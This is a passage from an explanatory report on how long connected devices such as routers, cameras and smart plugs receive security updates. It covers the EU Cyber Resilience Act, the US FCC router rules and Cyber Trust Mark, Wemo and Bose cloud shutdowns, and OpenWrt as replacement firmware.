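The duty to fix flaws covers the whole product, including parts from other companies. A brand must fix a flaw in its router even if the flaw is in the chip maker's code or an old Linux kernel. The brand must also keep an SBOM that lists at least the main components, but it doesn't have to publish it, so the owner of a white-label camera may still be unable to find out who wrote the firmware.

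The words "where applicable" also qualify the requirement that a product be able to receive updates. The manufacturer of a cheap sensor without an installer could argue that this requirement doesn't apply to its product. It would have to justify this in its technical documents and reduce the risk another way, such as by telling buyers to use the sensor only on a trusted network. But the separate duty to fix flaws would still apply, and the manufacturer could probably meet it only by replacing the sensors. A device that escapes the UK's update rule would therefore probably be difficult to sell legally in the EU.

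### How long support must last

Article 13 requires a support period that reflects how long people can be expected to use the product. It must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. The Act's introduction names routers, modems and switches among the products that often need longer support.

Manufacturers will be tempted to treat five years as the standard. If routers last six years on average, as in the earlier illustration, about 43% would still be in use when five years of support ended. National authorities will publish average support periods for different types of product. If the averages for a type look inadequate, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can set a longer minimum. A single country can't set a longer minimum for products on general sale, because the Act bars member states from adding their own security requirements.

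The requirements apply to each unit, so the five-year support period seems to start when the manufacturer first supplies that unit in the EU. A manufacturer that sells the same model for three years would have to keep extending the end date. D-Link's usual three years of patches after the end of sale would be too short for the last units. The period still runs while a unit is on the shelf, so a camera that reaches a retailer in January 2028 and sells a year later could have only four years of support left.

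At the time of purchase, the buyer must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Where technically feasible, the device must also notify its owner when that date arrives.

Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. The rule helps people who buy a used router or start using an old camera again, but it doesn't require manufacturers to write new fixes after support ends.

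### Devices already in homes

The Act has been in force since December 2024. Its duty to report attacks began on September 11, 2026, and its main duties begin on December 11, 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* listed the same dates in July 2026, and the 2027 date had not changed as of late November 2026.

For older devices, the rules depend on when each unit was "placed on the market", meaning when a company first supplied it in the EU for distribution or use. A router model from 2025 can stay on sale in 2028, but units first supplied after the deadline must comply. Shops can still sell non-compliant units that the manufacturer supplied to them before the deadline, an exception the UK did not make.

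The main duties apply to an older unit only if someone substantially modifies it after the deadline, for instance by changing its intended purpose. An ordinary security fix doesn't normally count as a substantial modification. If it did, manufacturers would have a reason to stop patching old products.

Many devices sold before the deadline must meet the EU's radio equipment rules, which have applied since August 2025. These rules require certain wireless products to avoid harming networks, protect personal data and guard against fraud, but they set no support period. The Cyber Resilience Act includes all of these requirements, and the Commission will withdraw the separate rules on the day the Act's main duties begin, according to *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30*, a notice from the Chinese research institute CAICT.

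| When a company first supplied the unit in the EU | Security rules for the product | Must the manufacturer report attacks? | Must it fix flaws under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | Neither of these two sets | Yes | No |
| August 2025 to December 10, 2027 | Radio equipment rules, if they cover the device | Yes | No |
| From December 11, 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Yes, during the support period |

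The older devices will take a long time to disappear. If routers last six years on average, about 19% of those in European homes in December 2027 would still be there ten years later.

### Reporting attacks

The reporting duty is the only main part of the Act that already helps owners of old devices. It applies when a manufacturer learns of reliable evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw in its product. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the steps:

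1. Within 24 hours, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours of learning about the attack, it sends general information and a first assessment.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available, it sends a final report.

The manufacturer files these reports on one website, which passes them to ENISA and to national incident response teams in the countries where the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also warn affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. If it doesn't, a national team can warn them.

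Manufacturers must report serious security incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the server that delivers updates, in the same way. The final report is due a month after the 72-hour report.

If the 2024 attacks on D-Link's storage devices had begun in October 2026, D-Link would have had to report them and warn owners in the EU, because the duty has no exception for end-of-life products. The company could still have refused to fix the devices. Without a fix, the final report might never be due, unless advice such as disconnecting the device counts as a protective measure.

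The public may not learn much from these reports either. ENISA adds a reported flaw to the European vulnerability database only with the manufacturer's agreement and after a fix or other measure is available. Withholding the flaw makes sense while a manufacturer is preparing an update, but it could leave owners of a device that will never get one depending on a warning from a company that may not know who they are.

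Manufacturers also don't have to report a flaw that no attacker is known to have used, such as WPSplinter, although anyone can do so voluntarily.

Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the website was running within days of the September deadline. Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published how many reports have arrived since, so it's too early to judge whether manufacturers are complying. The Commission must assess the platform by September 2028.

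National teams can delay passing on a report in exceptional cases, for example when a fix is nearly ready. The platform will hold details of unpatched flaws that attackers are using, so a breach could be very damaging. The Act requires ENISA to limit access to these details to people who need them.

### Example: a shop's own-brand camera

Suppose a European electronics chain imports security cameras from a Chinese factory and sells them under its own brand. A customer buys one in March 2028.

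The chain is the camera's legal manufacturer because it markets the camera under its own name, even though the factory designed the hardware and wrote the firmware. If the camera carried the factory's brand, the factory would be the manufacturer and the chain would be only the importer, which must check that the factory complied. An online marketplace that only connects buyers with sellers has neither role, which leaves a gap for products like Kimwolf's TV boxes.

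The same rule should cover internet providers. A provider that supplies new routers under its own brand after the deadline would count as their manufacturer, whether it sells them or gives them away. Proximus would then risk a fine if it kept waiting for Sagemcom and Broadcom, although the main duties would not cover its existing vulnerable routers.

**What must the chain do in year four?** With a five-year support period, this camera has support until at least March 2033. In October 2031, a researcher reports a flaw in the camera's video software, which came from the chip maker. The chain must:

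- tell the chip maker about the flaw
- get a fix written and tested, and send it to the camera without delay and free of charge
- publish information about the flaw once the fix is out
- keep the fix available until at least October 2041
- send the first warning within 24 hours, if it learns that attackers are already using the flaw

The chain probably can't write this fix itself, so it needs a contract, signed before the first sale, that commits the factory to several years of updates. It should also have its own copy of the source code and control of the signing key, in case the factory refuses or closes. If no fix is possible, the chain may have to recall the cameras.

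The maximum fine for ignoring these duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with revenue above €600 million. The threat of a fine gives the brand a strong reason to press its suppliers, an incentive Schneier found missing in 2014. It may also make some shops stop selling own-brand cameras, since the cheapest suppliers are unlikely to promise years of support.

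If the chain goes bankrupt, it must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers before it closes. After that, nobody has to provide updates for the camera, not even the factory. The ten-year rule for old updates is of little use if nobody pays for the server.

The Act doesn't require manufacturers to set aside money, source code or a signing key in case they go bankrupt. Its introduction only suggests that they consider releasing the source code when support ends, and it doesn't mention keys. A compulsory escrow arrangement, like the one Tschofenig and Farrell discussed, would have covered bankruptcy better.

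### Missing standards

European standards bodies are writing "harmonised standards", which translate the Act's general requirements into technical details. A manufacturer that follows one can presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers.

These standards matter especially for routers and security cameras, which the Act classes as "important" products. Their manufacturers can assess their own products only if they fully apply a harmonised standard or an accepted alternative. Otherwise they need an outside assessor. TV boxes aren't in that class, so their manufacturers can assess their own products, which is surprising given the size of Kimwolf and XCPE.

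In early July 2026, the Commission proposed delaying that year's deadlines for drafting the standards by two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). If the standards aren't ready well before December 2027, many router and camera makers could need outside assessors at the same time.

In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asks the EU to tie the Act's start date to the standards. Companies could then sell unsupported devices for longer if committee work on the standards were slow. DIGITALEUROPE also suggests temporary self-assessment, which seems better because it would relieve the shortage of assessors without delaying the update duties.

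### Objections from small firms and open-source developers

*Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten* (2026), a German press release from November, calls for slimming down the Act and relieving mid-sized companies. Most of the Act's concessions are for smaller companies. Micro and small firms can use simpler technical documents, and regulators can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. Assessors must reduce their fees for small and mid-sized firms. The Commission's non-binding guidance includes 67 practical examples aimed mainly at these businesses.

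None of these concessions shortens the support period. Providing updates for that long will be expensive for a company with one product and two programmers, but a botnet can use a small firm's camera as easily as a large firm's.

Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes the app developer Ron Elemans, who objects to having to provide free updates for five years after each purchase without changing which operating systems an app needs. The Act is somewhat more flexible than this, because a software maker can patch only its newest version if existing users can move to it for free and without paying to adapt their equipment. For hardware, restarting the period with each unit sold makes sense, because the last buyer of a router needs updates as much as the first.

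Open-source developers worried about legal duties for software they give away. The Act exempts open-source software that its makers don't supply commercially, and people who only contribute code to someone else's project. Developers can accept donations if they don't intend to make a profit, but selling the software or charging more than cost for technical support can bring a project under the full rules.

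Foundations and companies that provide lasting support for open-source projects meant for commercial use have lighter duties. They must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report exploited flaws in projects they help develop, but regulators can't fine them.

The manufacturer that puts open-source code in its product is responsible for most of the work. It has to check the code before using it and repair any flaws found during the support period. If it writes a fix, it must share the fix with the project so that other brands using the same code can benefit.

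## The United States: a security label and a bar on new foreign-made routers

The United States has no federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act that requires manufacturers of connected products to provide security updates. It has two narrower measures from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve devices that emit radio signals before companies can sell them. The first is the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label that the FCC has been trying to launch since 2024. The second, from March 2026, stops the FCC from approving new consumer routers made abroad. It would also have blocked security updates for routers that Americans already owned if the FCC had not waived one of its rules the same day.

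### What the Cyber Trust Mark is meant to show

Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) compares the mark to Energy Star, the US label for efficient appliances. A manufacturer whose product passes the tests can print a logo on the box, with a code that links to a public registry. Under the FCC's 2024 rules, each registry entry has to state:

- whether the device installs updates automatically and, if it doesn't, how the owner can get them
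- the date until which the manufacturer promises to find and fix critical flaws, or a warning that the device is unsupported

The UK lets manufacturers leave out the support period for a device that can't be updated, whereas buyers would see a warning in the US label's registry. But the label is voluntary, so a manufacturer with an unsupported product has little reason to apply.

The label is based on guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under NIST's baseline for consumer products, IR 8425, every part of a product should be able to receive, check and install updates, and the product should either install them automatically or consistently notify the owner. The manufacturer should also tell customers how long support lasts and when it ends. IR 8425A, from 2024, applies these goals to home routers and matches them to existing router standards.

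Neither document sets a minimum support period. In principle, a router with one year of updates could meet the update requirements if its manufacturer disclosed when the updates would end.

### Why the label has been delayed

The FCC set up the program in March 2024. It later conditionally approved 11 organisations to decide which products qualify (FCC, 2026) and chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead them. In June 2025 it paused the program because UL was part of a joint venture with a Chinese firm and had testing sites in China. UL stepped down that December, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports.

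On April 13, 2026, the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, a US non-profit that certifies connected products, as the replacement. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), staff were still reviewing UL's first recommendations and had not yet asked the public to comment on them. The government isn't paying ioXt for the work, so the organisations running the program have to share its costs.

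No product could have earned the label by that point because the FCC had not yet settled the tests. Manufacturers would then have to pass them, so probably no product carries the label in late 2026.

### The decision on foreign-made routers

The FCC's Covered List identifies communications equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC can't approve new models of listed equipment, which keeps them off the US market. Until recently the list mostly identified companies, such as Huawei and Kaspersky. It now includes categories of foreign-made products: drones since December 2025, routers since March 23, 2026, and more recently power inverters and advanced robots.

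Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers*, an explanation by a US law firm, says the FCC can add something to the list only if qualified national security authorities have found it to be a risk. A group of agencies convened by the White House decided that foreign-made consumer routers were a risk, whichever company made them. The FCC (2026) published the group's reasoning with its decision.

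A router generally counts as foreign-made if any major stage of its production, including design and development, happens abroad, which leaves very few exceptions. In July, Hively found no router that was entirely American (*There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*, 2026). The decision also covers routers that internet providers supply to homes, but not equipment used only by businesses or the military.

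People can keep using their routers, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC had already approved. However, the Cyber Trust Mark rules exclude equipment on the Covered List, so nearly all consumer routers are now ineligible for the label unless they get an exemption.

### How the decision threatened security updates

The problem came from a rule about changing devices after approval:

1. Some changes to an approved device require a new approval. The FCC exempts "permissive changes". The simplest kind, Class I, doesn't worsen the characteristics that the manufacturer reported to the FCC, and it generally needs no paperwork. Security updates can fall into this class.
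2. In October 2025, the FCC removed this exemption for equipment on the Covered List.
3. In March 2026, foreign-made routers joined the list, including models already in people's homes. Their manufacturers could no longer use the exemption, and they couldn't get a new approval either.

The FCC addressed this on the day of the decision. FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allowed updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least March 1, 2027. These included security patches and changes that keep a router working with new operating systems.

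The FCC said the date matched an exemption from the Department of War, but *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, points out that the published decision contained no such exemption.

With the six-year mean life assumed earlier, about 86% of the routers in use at the time of the decision would still have been in use when the waiver expired. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that cutting off updates would seem to defeat the purpose of the decision, though the deadline might push companies to move production to the United States. While companies decided whether to move, owners would have borne the risk of using routers that no longer received updates.

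On May 8, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) moved the date to at least January 1, 2029. By then, about 63% of the routers in use at the time of the decision would still be in use, plus any older models sold since. The new waiver also covers Class II changes, for which manufacturers must submit test results. This could matter for a flaw like WPSplinter, because replacing a router's Wi-Fi software might affect how its radio performs.

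| What the manufacturer wants to do | Models approved before March 23, 2026 | New models with an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the router | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send software fixes | Allowed until at least January 1, 2029 | Allowed while the exemption lasts |
| Change the hardware | Barred, apart from some one-year waivers | Allowed under the usual rules |

*Companies can't import or sell new foreign-made models without an exemption.*

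The table's last column does not show a possible gap in the waiver, which covers only routers approved before the decision. If the FCC approves a new router under an exemption that ends in October 2027 and nobody renews the exemption, the router would seem to return to the Covered List without a waiver. Its manufacturer might then be unable to patch it.

The FCC may well close this gap. It has proposed making the update waivers permanent, and its engineering office wants the permanent rule to cover similar equipment added to the list later. In the same proposal, the FCC asks whether equipment approvals should expire after a fixed term. If they do, the FCC will need to ensure that manufacturers can still patch devices whose approval has expired.

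The October 2025 rule may still block fixes for some Hikvision and Dahua cameras. Certain equipment from both companies has been on the list since 2021, and the router waivers don't mention it.

Even a permanent waiver would only allow manufacturers to release updates, not require them to, and it wouldn't help routers that have reached end of life.

### Which companies have exemptions

A manufacturer can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a "conditional approval", which exempts particular routers for up to 18 months. The manufacturer has to disclose its owners, list the router's components and where they come from, and present a plan for making the router in the United States. It then reports on that plan every quarter.

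The application covers who is responsible for software updates and where the firmware comes from, but not how long the updates will continue or how quickly the company has fixed past flaws. Companies that need a new exemption every 18 months have a strong reason to accept conditions. The government could require five years of updates as a condition of exemption, as the EU generally will for sale there, without a new law on support periods.

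Netgear, Adtran and Amazon's eero received the first router exemptions in April. These end in October 2027, according to CAICT's *United States*. *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that ASUS received an exemption in September that runs until March 6, 2028, and that Comtrend received one too. Zyxel and EnGenius also have exemptions, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

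TP-Link, possibly the largest supplier of routers to American homes and small businesses, still had none on November 20. Slashdot's *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that the company can sell its older models but not its new Wi-Fi 8 routers. TP-Link plans to start assembling routers in Mississippi as early as 2027. The move may not be enough, since officials also want to know who controls the company, and they review applications in secret.

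### The security case

The government gives two reasons for the decision in its finding. First, the country depends on foreign suppliers for routers that its economy and defence need, and a foreign power could disrupt the supply. Second, foreign-made routers could contain backdoors, and attackers have already used foreign-made routers against American targets.

There is good evidence for the attacks. The finding cites three Chinese hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, and a Microsoft report on hackers who used compromised routers to try common passwords on many customers' accounts.

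These attacks don't show that foreign production was the cause. If nearly all consumer routers are made abroad, hackers who ignore origin will still use mostly foreign-made ones. The finding gives no example of a manufacturer planting a backdoor in a consumer router, though the agencies may have secret evidence.

The better argument for caring about origin is that a government could force a company under its control to sign a malicious update, which routers would accept as genuine. Google's account of the TV-box manufacturer Videostrong suggests that a manufacturer can itself be the attacker.

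This risk depends much more on who controls the firmware and the keys than on where a factory assembles the router. The decision rightly covers design and development, but it treats a company in Taiwan or Germany the same as one in China. It also leaves the risk in place for routers already in homes, because the waiver lets their manufacturers keep sending updates. The FCC was still right to issue the waiver, because attackers routinely exploit known flaws, while malicious updates from router manufacturers appear to be much rarer.

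### What origin says about patching

Volt Typhoon is an awkward example for the government, because its KV botnet consisted mostly of end-of-life routers from two American companies, Cisco and Netgear. Netgear was among the first companies to receive an exemption, but the exemption does not indicate how long it will support its new models.

Experts told CNET that attackers often used TP-Link routers because so many people own them, and that American companies' routers had the same flaws, according to 3DTested's *FCC bans import of new consumer routers not made in the US*. The article adds that Salt Typhoon often targeted Cisco equipment. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the decision exempts business routers of that kind.

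WPSplinter is another case where restricting the country of manufacture wouldn't have helped, since the faulty code came from Broadcom, an American company. A router assembled in Mississippi with the same chip and SDK would have the same flaw.

None of these cases is a systematic comparison of patching by country. But the German router study described earlier found large differences between vendors, so a vendor's patching record is probably a better guide than its location.

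### Could the decision keep old routers in use?

If fewer new models reach the market, prices could rise and people might keep their old routers longer. There is some evidence of supply problems. Manufacturers can't freely change the hardware of an approved foreign-made model, even to replace a part that has become scarce. In May, AT&T told the FCC that its suppliers needed to use different memory modules and change the base materials of some components. The FCC accepted in *AT&T Services, Inc. Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) that shortages could disrupt broadband service, and it allowed these changes for one year.

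The equipment maker Sercomm got a similar waiver in June because some of its parts, such as diodes and crystals, had reached end of life, according to the FCC's *Sercomm Corporation Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers* reports that members of two broadband associations also received one.

These waivers show that the rules could have caused shortages, but not that people are keeping routers longer. That effect may be small, because anyone with an unsupported router can still buy a replacement and several large brands can now introduce new models.

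Even a modest delay in replacing routers would matter for security. If the mean life of a router rose from six years to seven, the share still in use after ten years would rise from about 19% to 24%. There would be roughly a quarter more of these old routers, and most of them would probably not get updates.

The decision could also leave buyers with older software in newly bought routers, because manufacturers may fix flaws only in new models, as seems to have happened with WPSplinter. A company that can sell only its older designs has to deliberately update their software, and many manufacturers have a poor record of doing that.

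## Wemo and OpenWrt: devices after the vendor leaves

The FCC's waiver lets router manufacturers keep sending updates, but any manufacturer can still decide to stop. In January 2026 the electronics company Belkin shut down the servers behind Wemo, its brand of smart plugs, light switches and appliances. Volunteers maintain OpenWrt, a free operating system that can replace the original firmware on some routers after the vendor stops supporting them. It runs on only a small part of the equipment that vendors have abandoned.

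### What stopped working

Wemo devices relied on Belkin's cloud service for control from outside the home and for voice commands through Alexa or Google Assistant. Belkin's *Wemo Support Ending* says both stopped on January 31, 2026. The Wemo app also stopped working, even for control from inside the home.

Belkin lists 27 affected models, including a coffee maker, a baby monitor and several heaters. Eight of them also work with HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling devices over the home network, and kept working for owners who had already set them up in HomeKit. The other 19 lost their smart functions. Four models that use Thread, a low-power wireless standard, were unaffected.

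Belkin emailed a final reminder a week before the deadline (9to5Mac, 2026). Owners who missed the deadline can no longer add a device to HomeKit, and those who did add one can't reconfigure it. Someone who replaces an old router could therefore lose HomeKit control of their plugs unless they give the new network the same name and password, which is a reason to keep a router that has itself reached end of life.

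Belkin offered refunds only for products still under warranty, and 9to5Google quotes the company calling them partial. Based on Belkin's last-sale dates and warranty periods, only two models could still qualify: an outdoor plug last sold in May 2023 and a small indoor plug last sold that November. Both work with HomeKit. Unless a shop sold old stock later, no owner of the 19 models that lost everything could get a refund.

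### Why updates end with the cloud

A cloud shutdown removes most of the update channel at once. The vendor's servers usually store new firmware as well as relaying commands, and owners often learn about updates or start installing them through its app. The vendor also has little reason to pay programmers to write fixes it can't deliver. Apple's app can still switch a Wemo plug on, but only Belkin could write and sign new Wemo firmware.

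The shutdown makes some attacks harder. Xiongmai's cloud service let attackers reach cameras behind home routers. They can't reach a plug that way if it has no cloud service, but an infected TV box on the same home network could still attack it.

A less obvious risk is that the domains from which devices fetch updates could lapse. If some Wemo plugs still download unsigned firmware, as one did in the 2019 traffic Bradley and Barrera studied, anyone who acquired a lapsed Belkin domain could send them malicious firmware. VulnCheck could have done much the same with ZBT's forgotten domain. Belkin may have fixed this since, and it can avoid the problem cheaply by keeping the domains registered.

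### Bose left more working

Bose ended the cloud service for its SoundTouch speakers on May 6, 2026, after postponing the shutdown from February. The speakers had cost between $399 and $1,500, and the original plan would have ended the app as well, according to It's FOSS's *Bose SoundTouch End of Life Gets Less Painful With Public API Release*. Bose instead changed the app to work over the home network and published technical documents so that other developers could write their own apps.

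| | Wemo | SoundTouch |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's app | Stopped working | Still controls speakers on the same Wi-Fi network |
| Setting up a device again | No longer possible through the app or HomeKit | Still possible |
| What still works | HomeKit devices set up before the deadline | Bluetooth, AirPlay, Spotify Connect and cables |
| What stopped | Remote access and voice assistants | Voice commands, browsing music in the app and most preset buttons |

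Bose treated its customers much better, but its speakers don't get security updates either. The documents Bose published describe how an app can control a speaker. A developer could use them to replace a lost feature, but fixing a firmware flaw would take the source code and a way to install a new version.

Bose advises owners to keep the speakers on "a secure, private network". This is sensible, but Kimwolf infected devices on private home networks through a visitor's phone.

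### What buyers could have known

Few people who bought these products could have looked up how long support would last. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), FTC staff chose 184 connected products in 64 categories, from routers to toothbrushes. They searched for this information for up to three minutes on each product's web page and up to three more on Google.

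The web pages of 163 products (89%) gave no support period or end date. A Google search found the information for 43 of those, usually elsewhere on the manufacturer's website. Neither the product page nor Google provided it for the other 120, which were 65% of all the products.

Some of the answers that staff found were wrong. Two product pages advertised "lifetime" support, but the manufacturers' support pages listed an end date of 2028 for one product and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. For another product, Google's AI summary gave the battery life, three to six months, as the length of time it would receive updates.

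The staff didn't check manuals or warranty documents, so some of the missing dates may have been in them. But they took most of the products from lists of well-reviewed models, and obscure brands are unlikely to disclose dates more often.

FTC staff thought existing law might already cover some of these cases. A company that advertises a smart feature and then stops providing the updates that feature needs may be deceiving buyers, and leaving the support period out of a written warranty may break a separate warranty law. Consumer groups had asked the FTC that September for guidance on products that depend on the maker's software. The staff paper recommends that lawmakers and enforcers investigate further, but it creates no new duty.

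### How OpenWrt comes to support a router

OpenWrt replaces a router's entire firmware, so the original vendor no longer has to write the fixes. According to OpenNET's *Выпуск OpenWrt 25.12.6* (2026), it supported more than 2,200 devices in October 2026, including routers, switches and access points. The year's main release, in March, added over 180, according to Mehrtens's *OpenWrt 25.12.0* (2026).

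Someone has to add OpenWrt support for each model. This is easiest when OpenWrt already supports the device's main chip, because the volunteer then mostly has to describe the rest of the board, such as its memory layout and which pins control the lights. lsd.cat's *How to port Openwrt to an unknown device with a supported SoC* (2020), written by someone with almost no hardware experience, covers such a case, an outdoor wireless unit that cost $10 to $20.

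The volunteer also needs a way to start other firmware. Many bootloaders can load a test version into RAM, so restarting the device clears a failed attempt. Others start only firmware signed by the vendor. OpenWrt's *Cudy LT400E v1* describes a router whose original firmware is based on OpenWrt but checks for a signature before installing anything.

Wi-Fi is another common obstacle because the chip maker's compiled drivers usually work with only one version of Linux. A port can otherwise work but leave a router without Wi-Fi. The project's developers also have to accept the new code, and someone with the device should test later releases on it.

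The device also needs enough memory. OpenWrt's *Supported devices* gives a minimum of 8 MB of flash and 64 MB of RAM, but advises against buying a device with so little because it can't run a current version securely and reliably. The page recommends 16 MB of flash and 128 MB of RAM. According to OpenWrt's *Warning about 4/32 devices*, standard versions since release 21.02 no longer run on routers with 4 MB of flash and 32 MB of RAM, which rules out many of the oldest and cheapest routers.

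### How updates reach an OpenWrt router

A standard OpenWrt firmware image leaves out any programs the owner has added, such as an ad blocker. OpenWrt therefore runs a service that builds custom images. The router sends the service a list of installed programs, the service builds and signs a matching image, and the router installs it and keeps its settings. The router's web interface has included this upgrade tool by default since March 2026.

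OpenWrt can provide fixes after the vendor stops writing them, but they still go uninstalled unless the owner opens that page and clicks.

The image service has had a serious flaw of its own. To avoid repeating work, it saved each finished image under a label calculated from the request. The label came from SHA-256, a standard function that turns any data into a fingerprint of 64 characters, but the service kept only the first 12. OpenWrt's *Security Advisory 2024-12-06-1* (2024) explains how an attacker could have combined this with a second mistake:

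1. The attacker requests an image and hides a command in the name of a program. The service runs the command while building, so the image comes out malicious but with a genuine signature.
2. The attacker adjusts the request until its 12-character label matches that of an ordinary request.
3. An owner later makes the ordinary request. The service finds an image with that label and sends the malicious one.

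Each of the 12 characters has 16 possible values, so there are 16¹², or about 281 trillion, possible labels. A graphics card that tries ten billion requests a second needs about eight hours on average to match a particular label. No computer could match a label that kept all 64 characters.

The service signed the image itself, so a signature check on the router wouldn't have stopped this attack. The IETF advises keeping signing keys off networked machines, but a service that builds firmware within minutes for anyone who requests it can hardly keep its keys offline.

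OpenWrt's volunteers had a fix running less than seven hours after a researcher at the Japanese firm Flatt Security reported the flaw early on December 4, 2024. They found no sign of abuse in the project's logs, but checked only the previous seven days, so earlier attacks remain possible.

### Replacement firmware gets old too

OpenWrt supports each release series for a limited time. The 24.10 series stopped getting security fixes after September 2026, six months after its successor appeared. In October, *OpenWrt 25.12.6* (2026) fixed 16 listed flaws in its encryption library and six flaws in the router's built-in web server that an attacker could use without logging in. Routers still running 24.10 probably contain some of that code. Most of them can move to the new series, but their owners have to know about it.

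An owner who installed OpenWrt in 2019 and never updated it is now in much the same position as someone whose router runs factory firmware that the vendor has abandoned. OpenWrt lists the 19.07 series as unmaintained, and 15.05 has had no security fixes since 2016.

Many people also have OpenWrt without knowing it, because manufacturers build their own firmware on it. In July 2026 OpenWrt fixed a critical flaw in the program that assigns network addresses. The program has full control of the router, so an attacker could have taken over the device, according to Open Source For You's *OpenWrt Fixes Critical Root RCE Flaw in DHCPv6* (2026). Field Effect's *Critical OpenWrt DHCPv6 flaw* warns that owners of products built on OpenWrt may have to wait for the vendor's update. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, expects that tens of thousands of such devices, and probably more, will never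 get one.

Attackers are using an old flaw in DD-WRT, another replacement firmware for routers. In March 2026 the security firm Fortinet found C0XMO, a botnet program that spreads through a mistake in DD-WRT's code for finding other devices on a network. ThaiCERT's *New C0XMO Botnet Malware Targets DD-WRT Router Vulnerability* (2026) reports that C0XMO then removes rival malware, restarts itself every 15 minutes and can launch 19 kinds of denial-of-service attack.

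Paganini (2026), in *IoT Botnet C0XMO Adds Competitor-Killing Capability*, probably exaggerates in describing the flaw as unpatched on "countless devices" since 2021. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-27137 Detail*, the vulnerable feature is off by default and normally accepts connections only from inside the home. Neither source gives the number of infected routers, and C0XMO also attacks D-Link, Zyxel and Android devices, so few of the infected devices may run DD-WRT.

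DD-WRT's developers have fixed the flaw, so the routers that remain vulnerable are mostly ones where nobody has installed the update. Some owners may never have chosen DD-WRT, since SSD Secure Disclosure's *SSD Advisory DD-WRT UPnP Buffer Overflow* warns that Buffalo, a Japanese manufacturer, sold routers with it already installed. Owners also got no early warning from the public CVE record, because the US vulnerability database published its entry only in July 2026, a month after the news about C0XMO.

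### Ports made with AI

AI has made it easier for people without much experience to add OpenWrt support for a device. *Datto AP440*, a personal blog post, reports that someone who had never made an OpenWrt image before built a working one for a Datto access point by relying on Anthropic's Claude. Installing it still required tampering with the device's memory chip.

*Building OpenWrt for the Radxa ROCK 4D* describes another success with Claude, this time on a single-board computer. OpenWrt already listed the board as supported, but its own build failed to start a customised system and the Wi-Fi didn't work. The finished version fixed both problems.

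Both are successes that people chose to write about, and neither device is an abandoned home router. They suggest that writing the code is becoming a smaller part of the work. An AI model can't open the case or press the reset button when a test fails, and it can't produce a vendor's signing key.

More ports also mean more code for OpenWrt's developers to check. In April 2026 Mehrtens, in *Policy for AI Coding Assistants*, proposed allowing AI-written code if the contributor understands it and takes responsibility for it. The project has also tried using Claude to review contributions. *AI code review (Claude, maybe Codex)* puts the cost of one review at about 25 cents, and *Activated Claude Code review on new PRs* describes a later automatic version limited to 15 reviews a day. At that price, money is unlikely to limit the number of supported routers.

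Restricted access to AI models might hinder volunteers who reverse engineer devices. In November, Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that AI companies were cracking down on people who use their models for this, and expects the work to move to models that people can run themselves. The restrictions are understandable, since knowing how a router starts its firmware helps attackers as well as volunteers.

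### How many abandoned devices this can reach

OpenWrt is made for network equipment, so it doesn't help with most of the other products in these cases, such as Wemo's plugs, Xiongmai's cameras or the TV boxes infected by Kimwolf.

Even among routers, the share running OpenWrt is probably small. In the US, 71% of internet households got their router from their provider, which leaves 29% who chose their own. In the UK survey, 16% of people had ever updated a router's firmware. If every self-bought router could run OpenWrt and 16% of those owners installed it, it would reach about 5% of households (29% × 16%).

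That combines surveys from two countries, and people who buy their own router are probably more willing than average to update it. But the other assumptions are very generous. Many models aren't supported, and replacing the firmware is harder than installing an ordinary update. It can also go badly wrong. *OpenWrt or Bust* describes a hobbyist who overwrote the bootloader, had to take the memory chip off the board to repair the damage, and then found that the Wi-Fi settings were gone too. The true figure is likely to be well under 5%.

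Internet providers could reach far more people. A provider that manages its routers remotely could move every router of a given model to OpenWrt without its customers doing anything, if it had the signing key and a working Wi-Fi driver. Volunteers are already doing some of the preparatory work, and the October release added routers branded by Jio and Airtel, two Indian providers. The provider would still have to test the firmware on its own network and help customers when something broke.

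A departing vendor could also use its last signed update to let owners install other firmware. The router should accept such firmware only while someone holds down a button on the case, because otherwise malware could install firmware the same way. This would cost the vendor little, but it has to release the update before the update server goes offline.

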